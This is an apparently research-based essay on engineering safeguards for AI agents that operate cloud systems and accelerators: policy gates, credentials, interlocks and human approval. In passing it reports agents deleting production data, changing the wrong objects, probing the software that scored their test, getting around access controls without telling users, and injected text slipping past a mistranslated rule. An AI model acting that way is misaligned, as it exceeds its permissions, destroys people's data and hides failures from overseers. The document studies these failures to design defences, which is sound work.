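Other faults appear only when a rule is applied to real work. Yu and colleagues therefore tested their rules on recordings of an agent working without a gate. In the domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. A company could test a new gate on its own logs in the same way before letting it block anything. This would reveal rules that are too strict, provided that the recorded work was acceptable.

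Rules that permit too much are harder to notice, because nobody complains about them. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel tests, an attacker's change to a calendar got through because the translated rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests methods for finding translation errors on deliberately inserted examples, such as rules that name the wrong person, resource or action, or that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse. A check designed only to find rules that cover too broad a resource found 95% of the inserted cases of that error.

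*AutoCedar* (2026) distinguishes between whether a Cedar policy is valid and whether it means the right thing. A program can confirm that the policy has valid syntax and fits its list of users, actions and resources. To test its meaning, the researchers gave it sample requests with known answers and compared it with policies from an independent source. Only tests of meaning can catch a valid rule that protects the wrong database. The gate will enforce a mistranslated rule exactly as written. Such a rule is a specification error, like those behind many accidents in industrial plants.

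### Rare accidents, simulated systems and missing rules

The most serious failures are too rare for most tests to measure. *InfraBench* (2026) includes action logs from 515 runs in which agents worked on infrastructure. Reviewers flagged 27 actions, but in 22 the agent was probing the software that scored the test. Only three were destructive changes to files, including the deletion of live copies of data from a Cassandra database. The review was incomplete, so there may have been more. If an agent destroys data once in 10,000 changes, as in the worked example of layered protection, a test of this size would probably record no cases.

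Researchers often choose tasks in which violations are likely. Half of the test episodes in AgentPolicyForge contain a violation. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen for the relevant failure, but by only 12.4 points on all 50. Such tests are good for comparing safeguards on the same tasks, but they don't show how many demands or losses a company should expect in a year.

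Simulated systems also leave out much of what makes production work difficult. An airline database in a benchmark changes only when the agent or the simulated customer acts, and the researchers reset it after every run. A real system may change between the gate's check and the action, or fail while the gate is reading it. None of the experiments measured the harm done when a gate refuses an action halfway through a migration.

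Another limit is that some rules are never written. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents harmless but often vague instructions for software operations, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 kinds of task. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The tools and the correct action stayed the same.

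The researchers tested five combinations of model and coding tool. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was referred to vaguely, for example as "the old one". Signs that a mistake would spread or be irreversible barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

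These rates are higher than a company should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions vague. The agents also ran without permission prompts, and the heavier services, such as the server management system Kubernetes, were simulated. But the errors included a kind that is mostly absent from the other experiments. An agent that deletes the wrong one of two old branches might not break any written rule, so a gate built from the written policy would allow the deletion. A credential limited to the test environment would keep the same guess from affecting production, although it wouldn't help the agent choose the right branch.

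## Deployed agents in control rooms and the record of human approval

Most of these experiments used simulated systems, but several laboratories now let agents operate real equipment. One is the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory, where a particle accelerator produces intense X-rays for experimental stations called beamlines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's practice and recommendations as of September 2026.

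### Limits outside the agent at the Advanced Photon Source

On one beamline, a user looked at overview images of a patterned device with a diagonal boundary and asked the agent to start a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, estimated the centre and sent those coordinates to a scanning tool in a single call. Conventional code then ran the scan and set the order of the motor, shutter and detector commands, so the agent could have picked the wrong place to scan but couldn't have put the commands in the wrong order.

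Du and colleagues treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A prompt can describe limits, but they want the device's firmware or the control software to enforce them. These layers should limit travel, speed, exposure and command rate, and block dangerous combinations of settings. The tool's own code should enforce a limit only where those layers can't. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and an operator must be able to override the agent immediately.

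They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS, the control software, which represents every reading and setting as a named channel. The gateway gives the agent access to a chosen list of channels, all read-only by default. Staff allow writing to a channel only if a workflow needs it. The same restriction applies to every harness, tool and script that connects through the gateway, and no change to the agent's code can remove it. Like any guard on a conduit, the gateway works only if the agent's machine has no other route to the control network. Its read/write rule doesn't check the values being written, so the limits on travel and speed are still needed.

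Another control comes from the way many beamlines run their measurements. The Bluesky Queue Server is a program that keeps a queue of scans and runs them one at a time. Agents reach it through a small tool server called BAIT MCP, which treats reads and writes differently:

1. If the agent asks for a motor's position, the Queue Server reads it in the background, even during a scan.
2. If the agent asks to move the motor, the request has to run in the foreground, in the single slot that also runs scans.
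3. If a scan already occupies that slot, the Queue Server refuses the move.

This is a permissive interlock that lets the agent move a motor only when the slot is empty. Nobody has to list which motors matter during which scan, and the agent's reasons for moving one don't affect the interlock.

Du and colleagues note that the interlock covers only requests that go through the Queue Server, so it can't stop a command from another program or an operator who moves a motor by hand. They therefore want every program that can move an instrument to share one lock, as close to the hardware as possible. They also note that BAIT MCP has no approval step. It carries out a write as soon as the agent requests it, provided the slot is free. Its developers left approval to the harness because separate approval rules in every tool server would be inconsistent and hard for operators to see. A harness without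 an approval step "will actuate hardware without review".

That arrangement needs care because the laboratory has changed harnesses repeatedly without touching the instrument code. Du and colleagues count this flexibility among their main successes, but it also means a routine software change could remove a beamline's approval step, so staff should test the step after every such change. The slot controls only when a write happens. It would accept a move to the wrong position between two scans, and only the travel limits could stop a harmful one.

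The accelerator is harder to divide than the beamlines because it has one control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Staff keep most agent work there read-only and allow writes only for well-defined measurements, such as an existing routine that scans magnets in the injector. In one read-only task, an agent searched two years of archived data for beam monitors that kept dropping out and identified the worst ones for repair.

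### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

The agents on the accelerator side use Osprey, a system from the Advanced Light Source, a similar facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a version that drafts a complete plan before it calls any tool. An operator can edit, approve or reject each step. Analysis runs in read-only mode, and any step that writes to the control system needs a person's approval.

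A mistake that interrupts the beam at the facility causes at least 30 minutes of downtime and affects experiments on more than 40 beamlines, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to move each of a set of adjustable magnets through its range and back while measuring the height of the beam. The agent found the right channels, looked up the range each magnet had covered in the previous three days, and wrote and ran the script. Preparation took a few minutes, compared with the several hours an expert would normally need, and the measurement took about an hour.

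*Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that the developers had deployed Osprey at seven US accelerator facilities by May 2026. They had replaced their own agent software with a general coding agent, currently Claude Code, and kept control of everything around it. In the published safety chain, a program screens the agent's code for risky patterns, and an operator then approves, changes or rejects the action. Another program checks that the channel is on a permitted list and that the value is within the facility's limits. The command then runs in a container, an isolated environment with a restricted connection to the control system.

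The *Architecture Overview* in Osprey's documentation gives a different order for writing directly to a channel. A master switch that can block all writes comes first, then the limits, then the operator's approval. This order spares the operator from reviewing requests that the limits would refuse. However, the limit check at this stage doesn't cover scripts, which depend on limits further down the chain. The master switch is a line in a configuration file, so it protects against the agent only if the agent can't edit that file.

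Facilities can set approval for each tool to "always", "skip" or "selective". Under "selective", Claude determines whether an action needs the operator's approval, so human review of the model's work depends on a model's judgment. The Advanced Light Source paper describes a stricter configuration in which operators approve all write access.

These are design reports by the people who built the systems. None reports how many writes the agents have proposed, how many the operators or the limits refused, or how many caused trouble. Hellert and Bertwistle's paper describes one experiment in detail and states that the safety constraints held, but an analyst can't derive a probability of failure on demand from that. The reports do show that engineers can build such limits around a working accelerator without making the agent useless. Du and colleagues point out that the beamline and Osprey teams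 worked independently and reached a similar structure. This supports the design only modestly, because both teams started with the same kind of control system and the same operating habits.

### Cloud and network operations

AWS introduced its own operations agent, DevOps Agent, with similar restrictions. The agent investigates outages, and AWS advises customers to grant it only read-only permissions. Once it finds a cause, it drafts a plan that, according to AWS, includes steps to fix the problem, confirm the fix and undo it if necessary. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that the agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. Customers configure separate "action roles" for these changes, so the role used for investigations doesn't need permission to make them.

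GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the same separation more strictly. It requires write permissions to be held in a different execution context from the model, and the two contexts may communicate only through structured data, not through shared credentials or memory.

Du and colleagues propose a similar division for the networks and Linux servers behind the beamlines, although they haven't deployed it across the facility. In their example, several computers stop sending data to a shared storage system. Agents with read-only access investigate the computers, the network and the storage at the same time. If the evidence points to a change in storage permissions, an agent proposes one specific correction to the responsible operator. A separate test then checks whether data is flowing again, because a command can run successfully without fixing the problem.

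Cloud engineers have fewer natural limits to work with than beamline staff. A motor has a furthest safe position that an engineer can write down, but "delete" has no safe range, because whether a deletion is acceptable depends on the object and on who is using it. This is why an interlock on deleting storage needs so many readings. Few companies send every change through a single queue, either. Terraform can lock its state file to stop two runs from changing the same infrastructure at once, but like the Queue Server's slot, this lock doesn't stop changes made by another route.

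The evidence on reliability is no better than at the accelerators. According to Help Net Security, a survey found that many claims about safe agents in operations cannot be tested because the supporting data is missing. The survey calls for figures such as how often agents violate gates and how completely a rollback restores the system.

### How much credit a human response gets

Most of these designs rely on a person to approve important changes. Process engineers have studied the related question of how much protection a plant gets from an operator who responds to alarms. LOPA usually allows the response a risk reduction factor of 10, in line with HSE's typical figure for operators. If a company claims more than that, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety system that has to meet IEC 61511.

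The factor of 10 applies only under certain conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the Buncefield explosion, divides the response into noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and doing it. The operator must finish all four steps before the process passes the point of no return. The time estimate should allow for an operator who is inexperienced or has never seen the alarm before. An operator must always be available, the alarm must indicate the hazard clearly, and operators must have a written response that they practise. The sensor, display, operator and valve must also be separate from whatever started the problem.

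A presentation by HSE (2016) adds that operators don't count as an independent layer if they rely on the ordinary control system's sensor or have other demands on their time. Some companies refuse to count people at all because of such difficulties. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, replies that instruments fail too, but expects companies to show by testing that operators succeed often enough.

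Approving an agent's action is safer than answering an alarm in that the agent waits if nobody responds, whereas a tank may overflow if an alarm goes unanswered. The operator is still under time pressure when the agent is trying to end an outage. But the operator often has worse information when approving an action, because an alarm should come from a sensor that is separate from the fault, while an approval request describes an action and a target that the agent chose.

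A closer comparison is one worker checking another's work, for which the fuel storage guidance allows much less credit for risk reduction. Suppose one worker has to open a valve and a colleague has to check it. If the worker forgets the valve, the colleague may never be asked to check it. If the worker opens the wrong valve and points it out, the colleague will confirm that it is open. If both use the same incorrect drawing, both will choose the same wrong valve. The worker may also take less care because someone else is going to check. The guidance tells analysts to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed, and to claim no reduction in risk if they can't.

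Each of these failures has an equivalent with agents. A script that deletes data may never trigger an approval request. An engineer who reads "Delete volume 7?" can confirm that the agent is targeting volume 7, but not that volume 7 is the right one to delete. Grigorev's approval failed this way because he shared his agent's mistake.

The guidance's simplest approach also gives no credit to a person whose own mistake started the event, so an engineer who gives an agent a bad instruction and then approves the result isn't a second safeguard against that instruction. A colleague who reviews the result might be, which supports the peer review Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage.

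### What people approve

Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Careful users could have similar approval rates, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The table compares the testers with Anthropic's model-based reviewer, which judged the same commands, and with the credit that HSE allows plant operators. HSE's figures are planning assumptions, not experimental results.

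| Who or what responds | Share of dangers missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | About 83% | 1.2 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 1.05 |
| All testers | 86.4% | 1.16 |
| Anthropic's model-based reviewer | 11% | 9 |
| Plant operator, typical | 10% | 10 |
| Plant operator, at best | 1% | 100 |

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own database would probably do better. Anthropic also published the results to support making its reviewer the default. But these caveats are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers refused and the 90% that a factor of 10 requires.

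The counts also suggest that having a person check commands after the reviewer would add little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which is a form of common-cause failure. However, Anthropic compared the reviewer and the testers separately, and a person who sees only the doubtful cases might pay more attention.

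People seem to look more closely at complete plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about the approach rather than danger, but a user who objects to the approach has at least read the plan. This supports Osprey's practice of showing operators the plan before anything runs.

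Approval habits also change with experience. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, gives figures from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. Use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Users' interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work for longer while stepping in more often on complex tasks. They seem to replace step-by-step approval with supervision. Part of the rise in automatic approval may be due to Claude Code's default setting at the time, which asked for approval and which new users may not yet have changed. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

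Supervision works only when someone has time to stop a mistake. Grigorev noticed his agent creating unwanted resources and stopped it partway through. At PocketOS, the database was gone nine seconds after the agent sent its request. An engineer watching the screen would have had to notice the request, understand it and act in that time, and stopping the agent wouldn't have recalled a request it had already sent.

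### Lessons from alarm overload

Plant operators face a similar problem in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them. The 3,700 alarms before the fire at the Toledo refinery averaged one every 12 seconds. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists floods and nuisance alarms among the problems that affect how much credit an operator's response deserves.

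HSE recommends reducing the number of alarms operators have to deal with. If an event isn't worth an operator's attention, it shouldn't raise an alarm, though the system may still log it. Related alarms can appear as a group, and an alarm for a very high level can replace the earlier one for a high level. Staff can temporarily silence some alarms if there are controls to bring them back when they matter again. HSE also wants companies to monitor how often alarms sound, how quickly operators accept and respond to them, and how many are repeats or nuisances.

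Much of this also applies to approval requests. The script at the Advanced Light Source moved each magnet through 30 positions in both directions, or about 60 movements. Asking the operator to approve each one would have produced many nearly identical questions. It makes more sense for the operator to judge the experiment as a whole, including whether now is a good time to run it, while a program checks every value against the limits. A company can also record how long people take to answer, to detect approvals given too quickly for the person to have read the request, such as a database migration approved in two seconds.

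The agent in the worked example of layered protection makes 200 changes a day, of which one in 10,000 is destructive. If an engineer spent a minute approving each change, the work would take more than three hours a day, and a destructive request would appear about once every 50 days. If a policy gate instead handled routine changes and sent the engineer only one request a day, the engineer could spend 20 minutes on each. One request in 50 would then be destructive, provided the gate sent the engineer every destructive change. It is hard to write selection rules that don't let a destructive change pass as routine.

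The survey that Help Net Security describes reserves human approval for changes that could cause widespread damage. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) similarly recommends approval thresholds that depend on the severity of the risk. It also advises users to agree on goals and boundaries with the agent before an automated session begins, when they can still consider the whole task.

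### When approval earns credit

An approval deserves credit as a protective layer when requests are rare, each is for a specific action, and the person sees the real target and effect. In an example from Osprey's documentation, an operator asks the agent to increase a magnet's current by 0.5 amps. The agent finds the channel and reads the present value, 1.2 amps. The software then prompts the operator to approve or reject writing 1.7 amps to that channel, identified by its full address. An operator who knows the addresses can spot a wrong magnet. Showing the old value beside the new one would improve the prompt by making an arithmetic error easy to spot too.

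If an approval request says only "Delete unused volume?", the engineer has to trust the agent's conclusion that the volume is unused. A useful request would show the readings that the deletion interlock collects independently of the agent, such as the times of the last write and the last tested backup, along with the date after which nobody can recover the data. The engineer could then notice if the agent had mistaken a live volume for an unused one, which is the justification called for in the fuel storage guidance. The request should go to someone other than the person who gave the agent the task, because whoever assigned the task may share the agent's mistake.

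The approved action must also be the one that runs. A lecture from UT Austin that discusses the Replit deletion recommends tying approval to a digest, a short code computed from the exact action. If anyone changes the action afterwards, the code no longer matches and the approval is void. Du and colleagues want the service that carries out the change to check again, just before execution, that the approval's conditions still hold. An approval stored in the agent's memory should never authorise a later action.

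A company can measure whether its approvals work by occasionally planting a dangerous request that the gate will discard even if an engineer approves it. Before the company could claim a risk reduction factor of 10 with 95% confidence, its engineers would have to refuse 29 planted requests in a row. The requests need to vary and look like real ones. They should also be rare enough that the engineers don't start to expect them, which would make them more alert than usual and the result too favourable.

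Approval is a formality when the same person answers dozens of similar requests an hour, sees only the agent's description of the action, or can't tell what a refusal would prevent. An analyst should then give it no credit for reducing risk, even if company policy requires a signature for every change. An approval process that barely qualifies for a risk reduction factor of 10 would still let through one dangerous request in ten, so an irreversible action also needs protection that doesn't depend on the person's answer.

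## Which rules can stay in the prompt and which must be enforced

A company gives its agents far more rules than it can turn into interlocks, so it must choose which to enforce. Government security agencies have published relevant advice twice, in December 2025 for industrial plants and in May 2026 for agents in general.

### Advice from the security agencies

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote the December guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, with seven others. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce false information that looks plausible.

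The agencies don't rule out AI elsewhere in a plant. Small predictive models can run close to the machines, for instance to detect anomalies inside a controller. Language models typically belong at the business levels of the Purdue model, where they may work on exported data. The plant should push that data out so that the AI system needs no standing connection into the control network. The agencies also want owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without human involvement, since a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

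Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation. Manual operation requires someone who can still run the process by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill. A software team whose agent has handled every release for a year could struggle to release manually during an outage.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed.

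Some of the advice is specific enough to test a design against. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Osprey's "selective" setting would fail this test because it lets Claude decide whether to ask the operator. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

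An example from the guidance shows why. A company gives an agent broad write access to let it install security patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Both documents give advice but no measurements, so they don't show how often a control failed or how much useful work it blocked. The May guidance recommends written "do-not-do" rules, a second agent that checks new tasks and hard limits at the interface, but doesn't rank them by strength. Its restriction to low-risk tasks also fits poorly with its advice on approving system resets and the deletion of critical records, which aren't low-risk. Every agency behind the second document also worked on the first, so the two aren't independent opinions.

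### Unfinished standards

Standards bodies have started on the same problem, but companies don't yet have requirements to follow. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints an international technical report that sorts AI in two ways. One is how the AI relates to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system |
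| B | A tool for developing the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Separated and controlled well enough to have no effect on it |

The report also classifies technology by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, the report identified no adequate methods at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply the usual ideas of risk reduction to any class.

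A large language model is almost certainly class III today. A company that used a model-based reviewer as its interlock would be using it at level A, with no recognised way to show that the reviewer was good enough. An agent behind an independent gate has a better chance of qualifying for level D. But the report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and an agent that makes 73,000 changes a year affects how often its gate has to act. The company could strengthen its case for level D by capping the agent's requests, so that engineers can design the gate for a known maximum.

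A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to follow the report. BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing functional safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the planned first part as requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A policy gate around an agent is an example of the second. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

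Carmakers may get numerical targets first. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese news report in German, describes a new international project on AI safety in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says one key figure for autonomous driving is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. That is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 permits. The comparison is rough, because not every failure in a car is dangerous, but it suggests the AI would still need separate protection.

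### Precision and severity

Baracaldo sorts rules more directly, by how precisely someone can define them and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. A list of forbidden words is precise enough for a program to enforce exactly. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, so enforcing it requires a trained classifier, which will sometimes make mistakes. No deterministic check exists for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user, so probabilistic methods are the best available. These pairings are reasonable, but at Replit a precise rule depended on the model's cooperation, and she attributes the deletion to that mismatch. Further training may make a model follow rules more reliably, but she still counts the model as a single layer of protection.

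When deciding which rules to enforce, a company should first consider the harm that would follow if the agent broke each one, because a precise rule may not be an important one. Baracaldo reproduces a sample prompt that tells an agent never to share personal data, always to verify claims, and to use markdown, a simple text format. The markdown rule is the easiest of these for a program to check, but it matters least.

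The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on AI guardrails, questions whether the idea of a guardrail is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. Safety engineers commonly rank measures in a hierarchy of controls, according to how little they depend on people behaving correctly. The version in IEC 61508, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints it, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

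At PocketOS, the first step would have been to use a token that couldn't delete volumes, the second to delay every deletion, and the third to add a prompt rule against using tokens that the agent happened to find. The order matters because people tend to start with the prompt rule, which takes a minute to write. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest asking, before any of these steps, whether a low-value process needs to exist at all.

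### Five questions

A company can combine severity and precision by asking five questions about each action an agent might take.

1. **Can engineers undo it?** They should count only recovery that they have tested, and only within the time before someone is likely to notice the mistake.
2. **How large is the worst result?** The loss that matters is what remains after engineers have undone everything they can. An hour's outage for every customer is still a loss after the service returns, while an unwanted message to a colleague costs almost nothing even though nobody can unsend it.
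3. **Can someone state the rule exactly?** Two engineers who apply it to the same request should always reach the same answer.
4. **Can hostile text reach the agent?** If outsiders can write anything that the agent reads, the worst result is the one an attacker would choose, and the attacker can keep trying.
5. **Does the enforcement point see the real effect?** A gate that receives only the name of a script can't tell what the script will delete.

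A rule can stay in the prompt only if the company can accept the loss that remains when the agent occasionally breaks it. An agent that writes 100 code descriptions a day and ignores a style rule 1% of the time leaves one a day for somebody to fix. If the same agent had 100 chances a year to delete a backup against instructions and did so 1% of the time, the company would expect to lose about one backup a year.

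Otherwise, the company needs enforcement, and the answers to the third and fifth questions determine what kind. If the rule is exact and a gate receives the real target and effect, the gate can apply it. If the effect is visible only somewhere else, often at the provider's interface, the check should happen there. A vague rule needs a different approach, because no gate can apply it as written.

Hostile text makes enforcement more urgent, but a rule that is dangerous to break needs enforcement even without it. The incidents at Replit and PocketOS happened without anyone attacking the agents.

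The table applies the questions to an agent that looks after the booking company's service. The agent reads support tickets, so hostile text can reach it in every case the table lists.

| Action | Can engineers undo it? | Worst result | Can the rule be exact? | Where is the effect visible? | Where the rule belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an incident summary | Yes, by correcting it | Staff act on a false account for a while | No | Nowhere; a program can't tell whether the account is true | Prompt |
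| Restarting a service | Yes, within minutes | Repeated restarts keep the service offline | For the number of restarts, but not the right moment | Provider's interface | Prompt for when to restart; gate for how often |
| Changing the number of servers | Yes, but not the outage | No servers left, or a huge bill | Yes, as a minimum and a maximum | Provider's interface | Gate |
| Emailing customers | No | Every customer receives false or private information | For recipients and volume, but not content | Mail service, except for whether the message is true | Gate for recipients and volume; approval for bulk messages; prompt for tone |
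| Running a script | Depends on the script | Anything that the credentials on the machine allow | Rarely | Operating system for local effects; provider's interface for the rest | Narrow credentials and limits in the operating system |
| Changing a database's structure | Only with a tested backup | Lost or half-moved records | For the conditions before starting, but not for whether the design is right | The database | Gate on the start; approval for the irreversible step |
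| Deleting a storage volume | Only until the delay ends | Live data lost | Yes | Provider's interface | Gate, with delayed deletion |
| Deleting backups | No | No way to recover from any other mistake | Yes: never | Backup account | No permission |
| Changing access rights | The rights, but not what somebody did with them | An attacker controls every account | For the agent's own rights | Provider's access service | No permission over its own rights; approval for anyone else's |
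| Editing the gate's rules | The rules, but not what passed in the meantime | Every protection that depends on the gate fails | Yes: never | The account that holds the rules | No permission |

The instruction "Restart the service if it hangs, but don't overdo it" contains two rules. The first requires the agent to judge whether the service has hung, which is probably the reason for using an agent. The second can become an enforced limit of three restarts an hour.

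For backups and the gate's own rules, the exact rule is "never", so the company only has to withhold the permission, including any indirect route to it. Old backups still have to be deleted, but the backup service can do that automatically at a fixed age.

The email row is the most debatable. The company might let the agent answer individual customers with only a prompt to guide the content, but a hospital probably shouldn't. Limiting the agent's access can also solve part of the content problem. If the agent can read only the bookings of the customer whose ticket it is answering, a malicious ticket can't make it reveal anyone else's.

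### What only instructions can carry

A gate can stop an agent from doing the wrong thing, but it doesn't specify what the engineer wants. An agent can obey every enforced rule and still accomplish nothing. If the engineer asks it to "get the storage ready for next month's audit," the agent has to work out which files the auditors will need and which are clutter.

Style preferences also have to stay in the prompt. An engineer may want small changes, plain explanations and code that resembles the code around it. A program can't check many of these preferences, but a model-based reviewer can help, and its mistakes won't destroy a database.

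The prompt can also carry instructions for situations nobody foresaw. Suppose an important client is demonstrating the booking page at three o'clock, and an engineer tells the agent to leave the page alone until four. No existing rule covers this, and writing and testing a new one might take longer than the demonstration. The instruction is much better than nothing. But the company can predict that it will sometimes need to halt changes for a few hours, so it can prepare a switch that suspends the agent's production credential until a set time. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was a rule of this kind, and he had no such switch to enforce it.

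Enforced rules should usually appear in the prompt as well. An agent that knows the limits can plan within them, so the gate has to refuse fewer requests. But the prompt and the gate can end up with different rules. If the gate allows three restarts an hour and an old prompt allows ten, the agent will make plans it can't carry out. A program can generate the prompt text from the gate's rules. Engineers should then test the result, because the same policy text helped one model in *SOCpilot* and hurt another.

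### When the rule is vague but the harm is grave

"Don't delete anything that a customer might still need" is a sensible rule, but no program can apply it. The company can't rely on the prompt alone either, because the loss could be permanent. The company has to find something else that it can restrict exactly.

The best first step is to restrict the agent's permission. The company could let the agent delete only files that it created during the current task, according to a log that it can't edit. This is stricter than the original rule and will block some harmless deletions, but keeping unneeded files costs little.

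For everything else, the company can stage the change. The agent moves old files to a holding area, where customers can't open them but engineers can restore them. It starts with a few customers and waits to see whether they complain before continuing. Some customers will try to open their files, which shows the company some of what customers still need. The holding period has to allow for records that someone needs only once a year.

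The engineer's approval of the permanent deletion comes last, and it helps only if they see independent evidence, such as when each customer last opened a file.

Baracaldo describes a related technique that divides a complicated instruction into small parts so that software can monitor and verify the model's work on each one and repeat it if necessary. This can reduce mistakes, but some parts may still require judgement. If the company can't narrow the permission, stage the change or give an approver useful evidence, it shouldn't give the agent the task. A person can do it instead, or the company can leave the files where they are.

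### Objections

**Better models will make gates unnecessary.** Stronger models tend to follow written policies better, and the failure rates in today's experiments will probably look high in a few years. Baracaldo cites a study by Jha and colleagues in which agents met simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. In more than half of the dangerous failures, it never told the user.

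Even if a future model makes only one destructive change in 100,000, the company needs evidence of that before it removes the gate. Collecting the evidence would take more than four years at 200 changes a day, and the company would have to start again with each new model. The company might also give a model that is ten times as reliable ten times as much work, and the gate would then have to block as many destructive changes as before.

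The objection is stronger for gates on minor, reversible actions. If a year's log contains only false alarms and the company could tolerate the worst result, its engineers can reasonably remove the gate. A gate on deleting backups is so little trouble to keep that a better model hardly changes the decision to keep it.

**A gate reliably enforces a wrong rule**, as the baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' experiment did. A rule that is too lax is harder to notice than one that is too strict. If the gate only lets through actions that would have happened without it, the company is no worse off. The greater danger is that the company trusts the gate and gives the agent broader permissions. A narrow credential with no gate may then be safer than an administrator's credential behind a gate with one missing rule.

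A wrong refusal can also do harm, particularly when stopping is unsafe. Rules can also conflict, as in Baracaldo's example, where one policy restricts an agent from sending email and another may require it to alert an emergency contact when someone is at risk of self-harm. If both rules are in the prompt, the model has to weigh them each time, whereas a gate requires somebody to decide in advance which takes priority.

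Hospitals deal with a similar conflict through "break-the-glass" policies, which let an emergency doctor open the record of a patient normally assigned to another doctor. A company can create such an exception for its gate, provided that a person declares the emergency, because an agent that could declare one itself could bypass the gate without human approval.

Enforced limits can make an agent less useful, but they don't have to be the same for every action. An agent that has to ask before every step saves little time, and read-only permission made Sankar and colleagues' agents far less useful at tasks that required changes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They describe five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

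The booking company could have its engineers observe the agent in staging and approve its actions in production. A firm boundary can even increase the agent's autonomy, because engineers don't need to supervise each command in an environment they can rebuild from code. How much the company gives up depends on how much of the agent's useful work is irreversible. That share is probably small for most operations work, and the company can check by counting irreversible actions in its logs.

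The objection to strict gates is strongest during an unfamiliar outage at three in the morning, when the company wants the agent to improvise and a gate may prolong the outage. The company can decide in advance to accept more risk in that situation, for example by allowing reversible repairs that normally need approval. It should still keep the agent away from the backups, because it will need them most if a repair fails.

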